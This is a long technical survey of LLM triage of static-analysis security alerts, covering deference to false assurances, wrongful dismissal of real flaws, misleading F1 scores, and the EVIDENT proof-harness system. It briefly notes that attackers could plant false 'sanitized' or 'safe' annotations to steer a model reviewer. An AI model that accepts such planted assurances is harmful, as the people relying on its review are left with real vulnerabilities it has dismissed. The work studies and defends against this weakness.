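The researchers tried eight ways of making a model less deferential. The table gives the results for deepseek-chat.

| Change | Gain in detection under false assurances |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | 11 points |
| Remove the assurances and keep the concerns | None |
| Reword assurances as claims "to verify" | 18 points, then 8 on new functions |
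| Print the source line beside each citation | None |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | 6 points |
| Check claims in a separate call and list the refuted ones as contradicted | 13 points, then 12 on new functions |
| Have the model judge without notes, then reconsider with them | 5 points |
| Judge first, then reconsider with the checked notes | 6 points |

When tested on new functions, rewording the assurances gained ten and lost five, which could easily be chance. In the first test it had gained 16 functions and lost one, with a p-value of 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons, but the researchers had picked the best of four prompts on the same functions they used to score it. Anyone who tunes a review prompt on a small set of alerts can make the same mistake.

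After this failure, they developed further remedies on one set of functions and tested the best one once on another. Checking the claims separately and listing the refuted ones raised detection from 54% to 66% under false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose by 6 points under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant. The remedy is therefore promising for one model but unproven for others, and it doubles the number of calls.

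Printing the cited line did not help, even though the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes near the fix were true.

### OpenAI's reasons for leaving the report out

OpenAI designed Codex Security, an agent that searches repositories for vulnerabilities, to start without any existing findings. *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives three reasons. A list of findings shows where a tool has already looked, so an agent that starts from it may concentrate on the same places and miss other kinds of flaw. Findings also carry assumptions about which checks work and whom the program can trust, and an agent that inherits these assumptions may only confirm or dismiss the findings when it should investigate. Finally, if the agent has seen the report, its developers can't easily tell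 what it discovered by itself. OpenAI provides no measurements in the post and concedes that existing findings can help with narrow, known classes of bug.

The little evidence on narrowing is mixed. In a pilot for *Trusting the Tool*, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes and 11 with them. When the notes were turned into a checklist, it judged only five or six pairs correctly, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list. In the main study, however, true notes about irrelevant operations did no harm. Neither result comes from a whole repository, where an agent has to choose which files to open and a misleading starting point should matter most.

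Researchers who build such systems also disagree. *vEcho* (2026) argues that a model which only consumes SAST output can verify reports but never make discoveries, and gives IRIS as an example. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) makes the opposite case. It describes LSAST, which passes the scanner's findings to a model to look for further flaws, and points out that IRIS detected 55 vulnerabilities where CodeQL alone detected 27. But the model in IRIS supplies taint specifications to the analyser, so this result shows that a model can widen an analyser's search, but not whether reading a finished report narrows the model's own search.

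The worry about inherited assumptions has much better support. OpenAI's example is a web application that checks a redirect address against a list of permitted addresses before decoding it. A trace would show the check, but decoding can turn a permitted address into a different one. If the report describes the check as sufficient, models tend to accept that false assurance.

A verdict alone can also shift a model's judgement. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated security analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The table shows how results on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions changed when the label was "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE".

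| Model | Change in detection (points) | Change in false-alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +28 | +24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 |

Detection and false alarms rose or fell together in every model, so the labels changed how readily a model flagged code without making it better at telling flawed code from safe code. GPT 5.2 shifted in the opposite direction to the label, and the entire effect came from "VULNERABLE", which lowered its detection rate by 9 points compared with a neutral prompt. The labels had more influence on judgments about flaws that require reasoning about program state than on judgments about flaws with a recognisable pattern.

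Milder wording reduced the effect of reassuring labels but not of alarming ones. In this version, Shahriar and colleagues told the models that the code had or had not passed its pre-merge security checks. In five models that followed the labels, the reassuring label moved detection by about 4 points on average instead of 11, while the alarming label still moved it by about 8. Telling models to ignore context outside the code did not reliably prevent the effect, and in a test with forged context it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly easier to mislead.

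*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found a more lopsided pattern. The study gave six models 497 whole files, some vulnerable and some patched, and varied what the prompt said about them. Firmly stating that the code had no flaw of a given type lowered detection by 7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 94 points for GPT-4o-mini. Stating that a flaw was present mostly changed little. However, under a neutral prompt, five of the six models already flagged at least 95% of the vulnerable files and 88% of the patched ones, so they had little room to flag more. The lopsidedness may only reflect this ceiling, a problem that the direction-aware measure reduces.

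These results are consistent with *Trusting the Tool* if the important difference is whether the model can check the claim. The model can read the code to check a note that line 40 lacks a bounds check. With only the label "VULNERABLE", it has no specific flaw to look for and can only decide how much weight to give the label. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested both kinds of statement on the same models and functions.

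It also limits how far OpenAI's second reason applies. Most of a SAST report is alarms, and models check specific ones fairly well. The riskier parts are annotations that mark a value as sanitized or a path as infeasible, and any line that describes the rest of the code as having passed. An attacker could also plant such assurances.

OpenAI's third reason is hard to dispute, and one of the better results in favour of showing findings illustrates it. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) put scanner findings into the prompt and asked models to verify them. Detection on code with misleading comments rose from 92.5% to 96.9%, and the models found 27 of 57 flaws they had missed before. But every sample contained a flaw that static analysis could detect, so a model that agreed with every hint would have scored perfectly. The scoring also looked for keywords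 in the reply, which a model could copy from the hint. Thornton did not measure false alarms. The hints may well have helped, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the models reviewed the code better or repeated the hints.

### What a data-flow trace adds

A model can examine each step of a trace, unlike a bare verdict. Iranmanesh and colleagues include such traces in their prompts and report that their guidance for each class of weakness improved precision without lowering recall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (2025) describes BugLens, which leads a model through an analyser's output in structured steps. On the Linux kernel, it raised the analyser's precision from 0.1 to 0.72. At Tencent, Du and colleagues' hybrid extracted the conditions along each flagged path and dismissed far more false alarms than a basic prompt did.

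None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the trace. BugLens's gain is over the analyser alone, and the Tencent hybrid also had an agent that read the surrounding code. Still, they suggest that program analysis adds much more than the 2 points reported in *Trusting the Tool*. In that study, the model already had the whole function, and the notes deliberately left out its callers and the functions it called. A trace through five files gives the model code and connections it might otherwise never see.

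The analyser can also check the model. In *VulnSAGE* (2026), the model receives the program dependencies behind a report and states its interpretation as facts with explicit premises. Program analysis then tests those premises, and the verdict uses only the facts whose premises hold. This addresses the risk that a model dismisses an alert by citing a safeguard that does not exist, but it can help only where the analyser can test the premise.

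### Before, after or not at all

For triage, the pipeline has to show the model the finding first, because that is the claim it has to judge. The evidence favours a specific claim, with the location, the path and the code along it, over a label such as "vulnerable" or "high risk". Sanitizer annotations and statements that a path is safe need to be checked separately before the model relies on them. If a team can't afford the extra calls for these checks, deleting all such notes is a doubtful alternative, because doing so lowered performance by 10 points when the notes were true.

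OpenAI itself now offers this arrangement. Its *Triage a backlog* describes a mode, separate from the search for new flaws, in which Codex Security takes existing scanner findings and treats each as an "unproven claim". It gives each finding one of three verdicts, including "needs_review" when the evidence is insufficient. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) builds a whole review on Semgrep and Bandit findings. After one set of agents has assessed them, a validator is told to treat the scanner labels and the agents' conclusions as hypotheses.

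Instructions of this kind proved fragile in *Trusting the Tool*, so the ordinary program code around the agents is probably the better safeguard. If an agent records a missing fact that could change the verdict, the code keeps the finding in "needs_review" even if the validator disagrees. In OpenAI's example, an application didn't check a login token's signature itself but sent the token to another service for verification. The agents didn't have that service's code, so the finding stayed open.

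When the model is searching for new flaws, there is a good case for withholding the scanner's report. This keeps the two sets of findings separate, so a team can count what the model adds, and it avoids any narrowing of the model's search that the report might cause. It also suits flaws that data-flow rules cannot express. But the model may miss something the scanner would have pointed to, and somebody has to match the two lists of findings afterwards.

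One compromise is to show the model the findings after it gives a first verdict. In *Trusting the Tool*, this was the only remedy that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points, though the researchers never tested it on their final set. The pipeline can store the first verdict, which largely answers OpenAI's objection about evaluation and shows which judgements the findings changed. But this approach gives little protection against false assurances, so those still need a separate check.

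A team can also combine the approaches by running a blind search, saving its results, and then giving the model the scanner alerts that the search did not cover. This costs the most. A team that can afford only one pass has more to gain from triage if it has thousands of unread alerts, and from the blind search if its scanner already raises few alerts.

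## When the detector raises an alert and the language model dismisses it

Xiong and Zhang measured how many false alarms and how many real flaws an LLM reviewer dismisses, using several combinations of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5) and three agent frameworks. Aider finished each case in a single round, OpenHands gives the model an editor and a terminal, and SWE-agent is specialised for navigating a repository. For comparison, each model also judged the alerts without an agent framework, using a single prompt that contained the flagged file.

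### False alarms on the OWASP Benchmark

Together, the four scanners flagged 98.3% of the benchmark's harmless programs. The table shows the share that was still flagged after the model's review.

| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

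The best combination still flagged about 83 harmless programs. Comparing the scanners with each other would have removed far fewer false alarms, because they share most of their mistakes. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube agreed on 710 false alarms, while only 14 came from CodeQL alone and 11 from Semgrep alone. More rules of the same kind would not have removed the shared false alarms.

The agents often worked out which value a program would actually use, a step the scanners skip. One program uses a harmless constant whenever (7 × 18) + 106 is greater than 200, which it always is. The agent did the arithmetic and saw that the dangerous branch could never run. Another program names a weak encryption mode as a fallback, but a settings file selects a stronger one. The agent found and read that file.

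DeepSeek did slightly worse as an agent than with a plain prompt. Xiong and Zhang examined 145 harmless programs that DeepSeek cleared with the plain prompt but flagged when it ran in SWE-agent. With more freedom to explore, it had shifted from checking the alert to looking for any weakness, such as a missing cookie attribute or an error message that revealed too much.

All the figures in the table come from harmless programs, so they don't measure missed flaws. A reviewer that dismissed every alert would score 0%, which is better than every combination in the table.

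### Which real flaws the agent dismissed

Xiong and Zhang ran only their best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, on the benchmark's vulnerable programs. It finished 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314. It had also correctly dismissed about 1,220 false alarms, so roughly one in five of its dismissals was wrong. If a review costs $15, closing all the dismissed alerts without review would save money only if a missed flaw cost less than about $73. That threshold would be higher in ordinary code, where a smaller share of alerts are real flaws.

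The mistakes were very unevenly spread across types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Share of real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection (into directory and XML queries) | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting (attacker's script runs in a user's browser) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1% |
| Command injection | 2% |
| Cookie without the Secure flag | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% |
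| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four types account for about 27% of the vulnerable programs but 92% of the wrongful dismissals. A dismissal is much stronger evidence of a false alarm for some types than for others. On command injection, the agent dismissed 98% of the false alarms and 2% of the real flaws, so a dismissal divides the odds that the alert is real by about 40. On weak hashing, a dismissal would divide those odds by less than 1.2 even if the agent had dismissed every false alarm.

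A reviewer can usually resolve an injection alert by checking in the code whether an attacker's data can reach a dangerous call. A weak-hashing alert has no such path to trace, so the reviewer has to decide whether the algorithm is strong enough for its purpose, which depends on outside knowledge and on what the team considers acceptable. Xiong and Zhang report that the agent may treat these alerts as best-practice advice, or infer a safeguard that doesn't exist.

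The agents also misjudged alerts about cookies without the Secure flag, which stops a browser from sending a cookie over an unencrypted connection. They dismissed half the real cases, and they upheld some false alarms because a different attribute, SameSite, was missing or because a user could influence the cookie's value. Stating the policy in the prompt would fix part of the problem, because an agent can't tell from the code whether a team wants every cookie without the flag reported.

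A different system dismissed far fewer real flaws on the same benchmark. In *QASecClaw*, Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026) gave Semgrep's alerts to the model Qwen 3.5 Plus, with the type of weakness named in the prompt. The model dismissed 496 of 560 false alarms and 40 of 1,273 real flaws (about 3%). Judging by the recall for each type of weakness, 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, in which a program puts untrusted data where later code will trust it. Semgrep had found 68 of these violations, so the model dismissed nearly half of them.

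The same system dismissed only four real cases of weak cryptography or hashing. This looks much better than SWE-agent's record, but Semgrep raised no false alarms of these types in the test, so a model that upheld every such alert would have been perfect. About 10 to 15 of the 122 batches of alerts failed because of network problems and similar errors, so around a tenth of the alerts never got a verdict. The system keeps these alerts, which is the safe way to treat an indeterminate result, but the real flaws among them then count as correctly kept.

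### Fifty alerts from real Java projects

Xiong and Zhang also tested all their combinations on alerts from Vul4J, a collection of known vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. CodeQL raised 3,426 alerts on the vulnerable versions, and the researchers sampled 50. Two matched a known security fix, and the first author judged the other 48 by hand, which took about 20 hours. The final labels were 31 false alarms and 19 real flaws.

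The study reports the results as percentages of all alerts, which hides how many real flaws each reviewer lost. Converted into counts, they are:

| Model and set-up | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain prompt | 19 of 31 | 5 of 19 | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 77.8% |
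| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat, plain prompt | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat, Aider | 17 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat, SWE-agent | 15 of 29 | 2 of 19 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 24 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5, Aider | 25 of 27 | 8 of 14 | 83.3% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 80.0% |
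| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 25 of 28 | 9 of 19 | 80.6% |

GPT-5 with OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest share and the figure quoted in the study's abstract, but it also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. Claude with OpenHands dismissed only two real flaws and still removed two-thirds of the false alarms. DeepSeek with OpenHands dismissed none of its 19 real flaws, but it left 19 of the 31 false alarms in place. With so few real flaws tested, its true rate of dismissing them could still be as high as about 15%.

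Where the totals are below 31 and 19, some alerts are missing from the results. For GPT-5 with Aider, nine are missing, including five real flaws. Anyone building a pipeline would have to decide how to handle such alerts.

The F1 score, which many triage studies use to rank reviewers, conceals the losses. It combines precision and recall, with false alarms as the class to be found:

```
F1 = 2D / (2D + W + K)

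D = false alarms dismissed
W = real flaws dismissed
K = false alarms kept
```

The formula leaves out real flaws that the reviewer correctly keeps, and it counts dismissing a real flaw the same as leaving a false alarm for someone to read. A reviewer that dismissed all 50 alerts without reading them would score 76.5%, higher than half of the combinations in the table.

The score also depends on the mix of alerts. If 90% of a queue were false alarms, dismissing everything would score about 95%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four hand-labelled sets of warnings the models had not seen before. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.96, and part of that range may come from the mix of warnings. The paper also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is a fairer single score because it takes all four outcomes into account and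 is zero for a reviewer no better than guessing. A team deciding whether to close alerts still needs the two counts. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, did not help in most of the paper's tests.

With a plain prompt, DeepSeek left fewer false alarms on the OWASP Benchmark than it did with agent frameworks, but it dismissed 11 of 19 real flaws in the Java projects. With each agent framework, it dismissed at most two. Some of its apparent skill on OWASP may therefore have been a tendency to dismiss alerts.

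### Why searching helped more than extra files

A model may have been trained on the answers to a public benchmark. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that leaked data inflated the scores of earlier machine-learning classifiers for alerts. Xiong and Zhang asked the models to guess the OWASP labels from the file names alone, and the guesses were no better than chance. This rules out simple recall of the labels, but a model could still have learned the benchmark's standard tricks.

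They therefore ran another test on five C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with generated inputs. The code dated from 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. Two raters labelled 50 CodeQL alerts, agreeing on 43 and settling the rest by discussion. They classified 22 as false alarms and 28 as real. The researchers then removed the agent's abilities one at a time and tried several single prompts.

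| Set-up, all with Claude Sonnet 4 | False alarms dismissed, of 22 | Real alerts dismissed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, all abilities | 21 | 1 |
| Without configuration files | 21 | 0 |
| Without tools for checks such as arithmetic | 20 | 3 |
| Without access to other source files | 10 | 0 |
| Without multiple turns | 9 | 1 |
| Plain prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Plain prompt plus the files the full agent had opened | 8 | 1 |
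| Plain prompt plus related code chosen automatically | 12 | 2 |
| Prompt modelled on LLM4SA, an earlier triage system | 17 | 9 |

Reading across files and working in several turns made by far the biggest difference. When the agent couldn't open other files, it answered "unknown" on 26 alerts that it judged correctly when it could, but it dismissed no real alerts. Failing this way is safe as long as the pipeline keeps the alerts marked "unknown".

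Giving the model the same files all at once did not help. Xiong and Zhang conclude that the benefit comes from gathering evidence step by step rather than from the amount of code in the prompt. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms in the sample came from a rule about unused variables. In one of them, the agent searched for the variable's name and found a use 64 lines below its declaration. The step-by-step approach may have helped because a text search easily finds a later use that a model could miss when reading a long file.

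This also limits what the test shows about security triage. "Real" here often means only that the alert describes the code accurately, and an attacker can seldom exploit an unused variable. Losing 1 of 28 such alerts is therefore not directly comparable to losing 314 of 1,411 planted vulnerabilities. Even on this easier material, the model dismissed twice as many false alarms with the LLM4SA-style prompt as with the plain prompt, but it also dismissed nine real alerts instead of one.

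### Prompts tailored to the type of flaw

If a model goes wrong because it lacks a clear standard for some types of flaw, the prompt can supply one. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote a short rubric for each weakness and tested ten models. The rubric for trust boundary violations, for example, emphasises whether the code checks identity and permissions at the boundary. On 1,974 CodeQL alerts from the OWASP Benchmark, Grok 4 dismissed about 85% of the false alarms, and about 98% of the alerts it dismissed were false alarms. This implies that it also dismissed roughly ten of the 1,449 real flaws, or less than 1%.

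They also collected 58 CodeQL alerts from seven open-source Java projects, 35 of them false and 23 real.

| Model | False alarms dismissed, of 35 | Real flaws dismissed, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5 dismissed none of the 23 real flaws in this test, but it dismissed 12 of 18 when it ran in OpenHands on the Vul4J alerts. The rate of wrongful dismissal therefore depends on more than the model. The prompt, the evidence and the alerts all differed between the two tests, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

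The ZeroFalse sample was probably the easier one. Of its 35 false alarms, 19 came from one project, and 11 of the 23 real flaws came from another, so many of the alerts may be near-duplicates. The vulnerabilities became public between 2014 and 2023, so the models may have seen the fixes in training. The researchers labelled each alert by comparing it with the fix for a known vulnerability, so they could have labelled a real but unrelated flaw as a false alarm.

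The results also don't show how much the rubrics contributed, because the full prompt added the rubric, a checklist and the data-flow trace together. The researchers compared it with a basic prompt that had only the rule, the message and some nearby code. On the real projects, the full prompt raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.62 to 0.96. (Dismissing all 58 alerts would have scored 0.75, higher than nine of the ten models scored with the basic prompt.) On OWASP, where the basic prompt already contained the whole file, GPT-5 improved only from 0.76 to 0.81, so much of the gain on real projects may have come from seeing more of the relevant code. The full prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on the real projects from 0.62 to 0.37, because the model dismissed so few alerts. A team should retest its prompt whenever it changes the model.

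### Newer models and harder alerts

Most of these results come from models released in 2025, and even those models look weaker on a benchmark built from newer vulnerabilities. *SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) combines 299 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, all reported after February 2025, with 2,438 groups of Semgrep findings from the same repositories, and counts the Semgrep findings as false alarms. The highest-scoring agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a detailed security prompt, dismissed 65% of the supposed false alarms but also 42% of the real vulnerabilities. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed fewer of the real vulnerabilities (28%) but also fewer of the supposed false alarms (about 45%).

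In this dataset, 10.9% of all items were real, compared with 7.3% of those the Gemini agent dismissed, so a dismissal provided very little information. The test was harder than ordinary triage in one respect, because the agents got only code locations, without an analyser's message or trace. Nobody checked the Semgrep findings by hand, so some of the "false alarms" that the agents upheld may be real flaws, but this doesn't explain the dismissals of catalogued vulnerabilities.

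Newer models have not solved the problem on kernel code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs.

| Reviewer | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Confirmed bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 |
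| BugLens with GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens with GLM-5.1 | 132 | 17 |
| BugLens with GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 |

Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent, and it could search the entire kernel source. Telling it to prioritize avoiding misses kept it from dismissing seven bugs and left only one more false alarm for people to read, so the instruction is well worth including. Even with it, Codex dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs. EVIDENT, the researchers' own system, leaves the decision to a program analyser and dismissed none.

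Apart from GPT-5.4 mini, which dismissed few alerts of either kind, these reviewers missed a larger share of real flaws than the 22% missed on OWASP. The kernel warnings are much harder, so this doesn't mean that newer models are worse. Also, 39 of the 40 bugs came from two groups of drivers, one for sound and one for a hardware bus, so one repeated misunderstanding could account for several misses. The results still show that a strong model with full access to the source can dismiss a large share of real bugs.

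### One verdict for several findings

Some wrongful dismissals happen because the pipeline groups detections before passing them to the model. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Burp Suite, a scanner that sends test attacks to a running web application. Burp combined 91 detections into about 30 alerts. If an alert contains both real and false detections, a single verdict on it will be wrong about some of them, however good the model is.

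At its best setting, reviewing whole alerts removed 42.9% of the false alarms and left the pipeline detecting 51.7% of the real flaws in the test. Reviewing each detection separately, with a prompt that told the model where to look for evidence, raised these figures to 47.6% and 62.1%. The test was small and used two applications built for security training. The separate review also sent each request again and examined the response, so splitting up the alerts may not explain the whole gain. But a team that merges similar alerts to save model calls should expect the same kind of loss, which it can avoid by letting the reviewer split a group.

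### When nobody would have read the alert

The figures so far count every wrongly dismissed alert as a loss. That is fair if a person would otherwise have examined the alert, but many teams have far more alerts than they can read. For those teams, the useful comparison is with leaving the alerts unread, and triage can help them find real flaws they would otherwise have missed.

In *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent*, GitHub reports that its security researchers found about 30 real vulnerabilities among CodeQL alerts on open-source projects within a few months. The alerts were for JavaScript code and GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically when something happens in a repository. The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is older than the Claude models in the tests above.

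The researchers divided each review into small tasks, each with a fresh context. For an Actions alert, the model first records which events start the script, what permissions it has and where an outsider's text enters it, with file and line references. In later tasks, it compares these notes with a list of common reasons for false alarms, such as a script that only maintainers can start. It then writes a report, checks it for gaps and opens an issue for a person to review.

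At first the model also identified the triggering events, but it sometimes listed only some of them or contradicted itself about the script's privileges. The researchers moved this work into ordinary code and left the model to look for permission checks, which take too many forms for a fixed rule. They also let the model read people's reasons for dismissing earlier alerts in the same repository. This helped it recognise local safeguards, although one mistaken reason could lead to more wrong dismissals.

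GitHub doesn't report how many alerts the system processed or how many real flaws it dismissed, so the 30 vulnerabilities show a benefit but not an error rate. The process also drops a report if information is missing or inconsistent, the opposite of what Ameen and colleagues do with failed reviews. Dropping such reports makes sense for researchers who search other people's projects and can't follow up on every report, but a team responsible for its own product should keep a report with missing information open.

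For cross-site scripting alerts, the researchers designed the prompts to help a person decide rather than to make the decision. The model lists what seems to make the flaw exploitable and what probably prevents exploitation. If it judges the alert false, it adds the label "FP" and its reasons to the issue. A reviewer can then skip the labelled issues on a busy day and check a sample of them later.

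## Requiring a proof or a working trigger before an alert is closed

Most of the triage systems described so far close an alert because a model has explained why it is false. Li and colleagues object that confirming an alert and dismissing one need very different evidence. A flaw is real if one possible execution goes wrong, so a reviewer who confirms it can name an input that others can try. A reviewer who dismisses an alert is claiming that every possible execution is safe, which no single run can show.

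A plausible explanation can therefore mislead more easily when it is used to dismiss an alert. It usually points to a safeguard, such as a bounds check, that may well exist. The explanation is wrong only if some input gets past the safeguard, and a reader who has just seen it has little reason to look for that input.

### A bounds check that negative numbers pass

Li and colleagues use an alert from the audio drivers of the Android kernel as their main example. A program on the phone sends the driver a number, and the driver fills that many entries of a fixed array. In outline:

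```
v = number supplied by the user        (64 bits)
if v > limit, reject the request
n = v                                  (stored in 32 bits)
for i = 0 to n - 1, write to items[i]
```

The check rejects large positive numbers but lets every negative number through. Suppose the array has 16 entries, the limit is 16, and the user sends −4,294,967,196, which is 100 − 2³². This is less than 16, so it passes. A 32-bit variable keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which represent 100. The loop then writes 84 entries beyond the end of the array.

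Someone who sees a comparison with the limit just above the loop could easily call this alert false, and everything in their explanation would be true except the conclusion.

### How EVIDENT closes an alert

In EVIDENT, the LLM writes a harness instead of judging the alert itself. The harness is a small C program that sets up just enough of the kernel for a static analyser to examine the flagged code in isolation. The analyser is Eva, part of the open-source toolkit Frama-C, and it needs a harness because it can't analyse a whole kernel precisely enough to settle such alerts. Eva calculates with sets of possible values instead of single values. These sets include every value that occurs, though they can also include values that never do. If Eva finds no possible error at a line of the harness, no execution of the harness can cause an error there.

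EVIDENT starts from the original detector's report, which lists the functions leading to the flagged line and the places the suspicious value passes through. Ordinary code turns the list of functions into possible starting points. For the audio alert, the LLM can start at the system call and rebuild a lot of kernel state, or start at the driver function and skip the earlier calls, along with any checks they make. Skipping those checks can leave a false alarm open, because the analysis then includes inputs that the real kernel would reject, but it can't hide a flaw.

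The LLM then looks up definitions in the kernel source and writes the harness. It creates the objects the driver expects and connects their pointers. For each numeric input, it must use the function `abstract_value`, which stands for every value the variable's type can hold, instead of choosing a number. In the audio example, the user's number can be any 64-bit integer.

Before EVIDENT accepts the harness, three checks look for mistakes that could hide a flaw.

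| Check | Mistake it looks for | Example from the researchers' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | The harness narrows an input before the driver code starts | The LLM added its own bounds check before calling the driver |
| Sink reachability | The analysis stops before the flagged operation | The LLM built an object with the wrong layout, so Eva hit an invalid access and stopped early |
| Path reachability | The harness skips part of the reported data flow | The LLM left a callback unconnected, so execution took a fallback route |

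Without the reachability checks, Eva would report no error at a line it had never analysed, and the alert would look false. EVIDENT sends any failure back to the LLM, which has a fixed number of attempts to repair the harness. If they all fail, the alert stays open.

Eva runs a quick analysis and, if that finishes, a more precise one with a 15-minute limit. If the precise analysis times out, EVIDENT uses the quick result. EVIDENT closes the alert only if the harness has passed all the checks and Eva has ruled out the reported error. The alert stays open if Eva's result still allows for the error or if even the quick analysis doesn't finish.

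For the audio alert, Eva begins with every 64-bit integer and removes those above the limit. The negative numbers remain, and some of them become 100 when the driver stores them in 32 bits. Eva therefore can't rule out the bad write, and the alert stays open. If the LLM had been free to choose a sensible-looking range, such as 0 to 1,000, the bounds check would have stopped every bad value in it. Eva would then have correctly cleared the harness, but the harness would have left out the negative numbers that make the attack possible.

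### Results on 200 kernel warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT with four LLMs on the same kernel warnings they gave to BugLens and Codex. They ran every method three times and took the majority outcome.

| LLM that wrote the harnesses | False alarms closed, of 160 | False alarms with no result | Real bugs closed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 102 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 13 | 0 |
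| GLM-5.1 | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 44 | 0 |

EVIDENT closed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs, but with so small a sample, the true share of real bugs it closes could be as high as about 7%. It also kept open a confirmed vulnerability that both an LLM filter and human reviewers had missed in earlier work.

The weaker models mostly failed by producing harnesses that didn't pass the checks, which adds review time but loses no bugs. GPT-5.4 mini benefited most. In BugLens, where the model gives the verdict, it closed 28 false alarms and four real bugs. One of the false alarms it left open depended on whether a limit on a count matched the size of an array. The model identified the comparison it needed to make but never looked up the two values, which were both 18. In EVIDENT, the same model only had to write the harness, and Eva did the comparison.

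With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT had an overall accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 73.0% to 76.5% for the methods that let the LLM decide. But those methods closed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs. Like the F1 score, accuracy counts closing a real bug the same as leaving a false alarm open.

The earlier cost formula gives a better comparison. Codex, when prompted to avoid misses, closed 134 alerts, while EVIDENT closed 102. At $15 a review, closing the extra 32 alerts saves $480. But 11 of the alerts Codex closed were real bugs, so the saving is worthwhile only if a missed kernel bug costs less than about $44.

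The researchers also changed parts of the design to see which ones protected the real bugs.

| Configuration, all with GPT-5.5 | False alarms closed, of 160 | Real bugs closed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM chooses the input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Full-range inputs, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| Full EVIDENT, but the LLM gives the verdict after seeing Eva's result | 98 | 4 |

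Keeping inputs at their full range prevented eight bugs from being missed, and the harness checks prevented one more. With the three other models, the checks rejected harnesses for real bugs in six cases, so they probably matter more when the model is weaker.

Returning the final decision to the LLM made both results worse. In three of the four bugs it closed this way, GPT-5.5 was wrong about how C handles integers, even though its input included Eva's output. A team that lets a model overrule a sound analyser can lose much of the protection the analyser provides.

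With GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms stayed open, and the researchers examined all of them. In 22 cases, the harness contained the relevant safeguard, but Eva wasn't precise enough to use it. In another 21, simplified stand-ins for kernel functions omitted something the real functions guarantee. Nine lacked a check that a skipped caller would have made, and four involved badly constructed objects. Better stand-ins would probably let EVIDENT close some more of these alerts, but a stronger LLM alone would do little about Eva's precision.

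### Why the harness checks are not a proof

Eva's proof covers the harness. It applies to the driver only if the harness allows every execution that could trigger the reported error, and the checks don't establish that it does.

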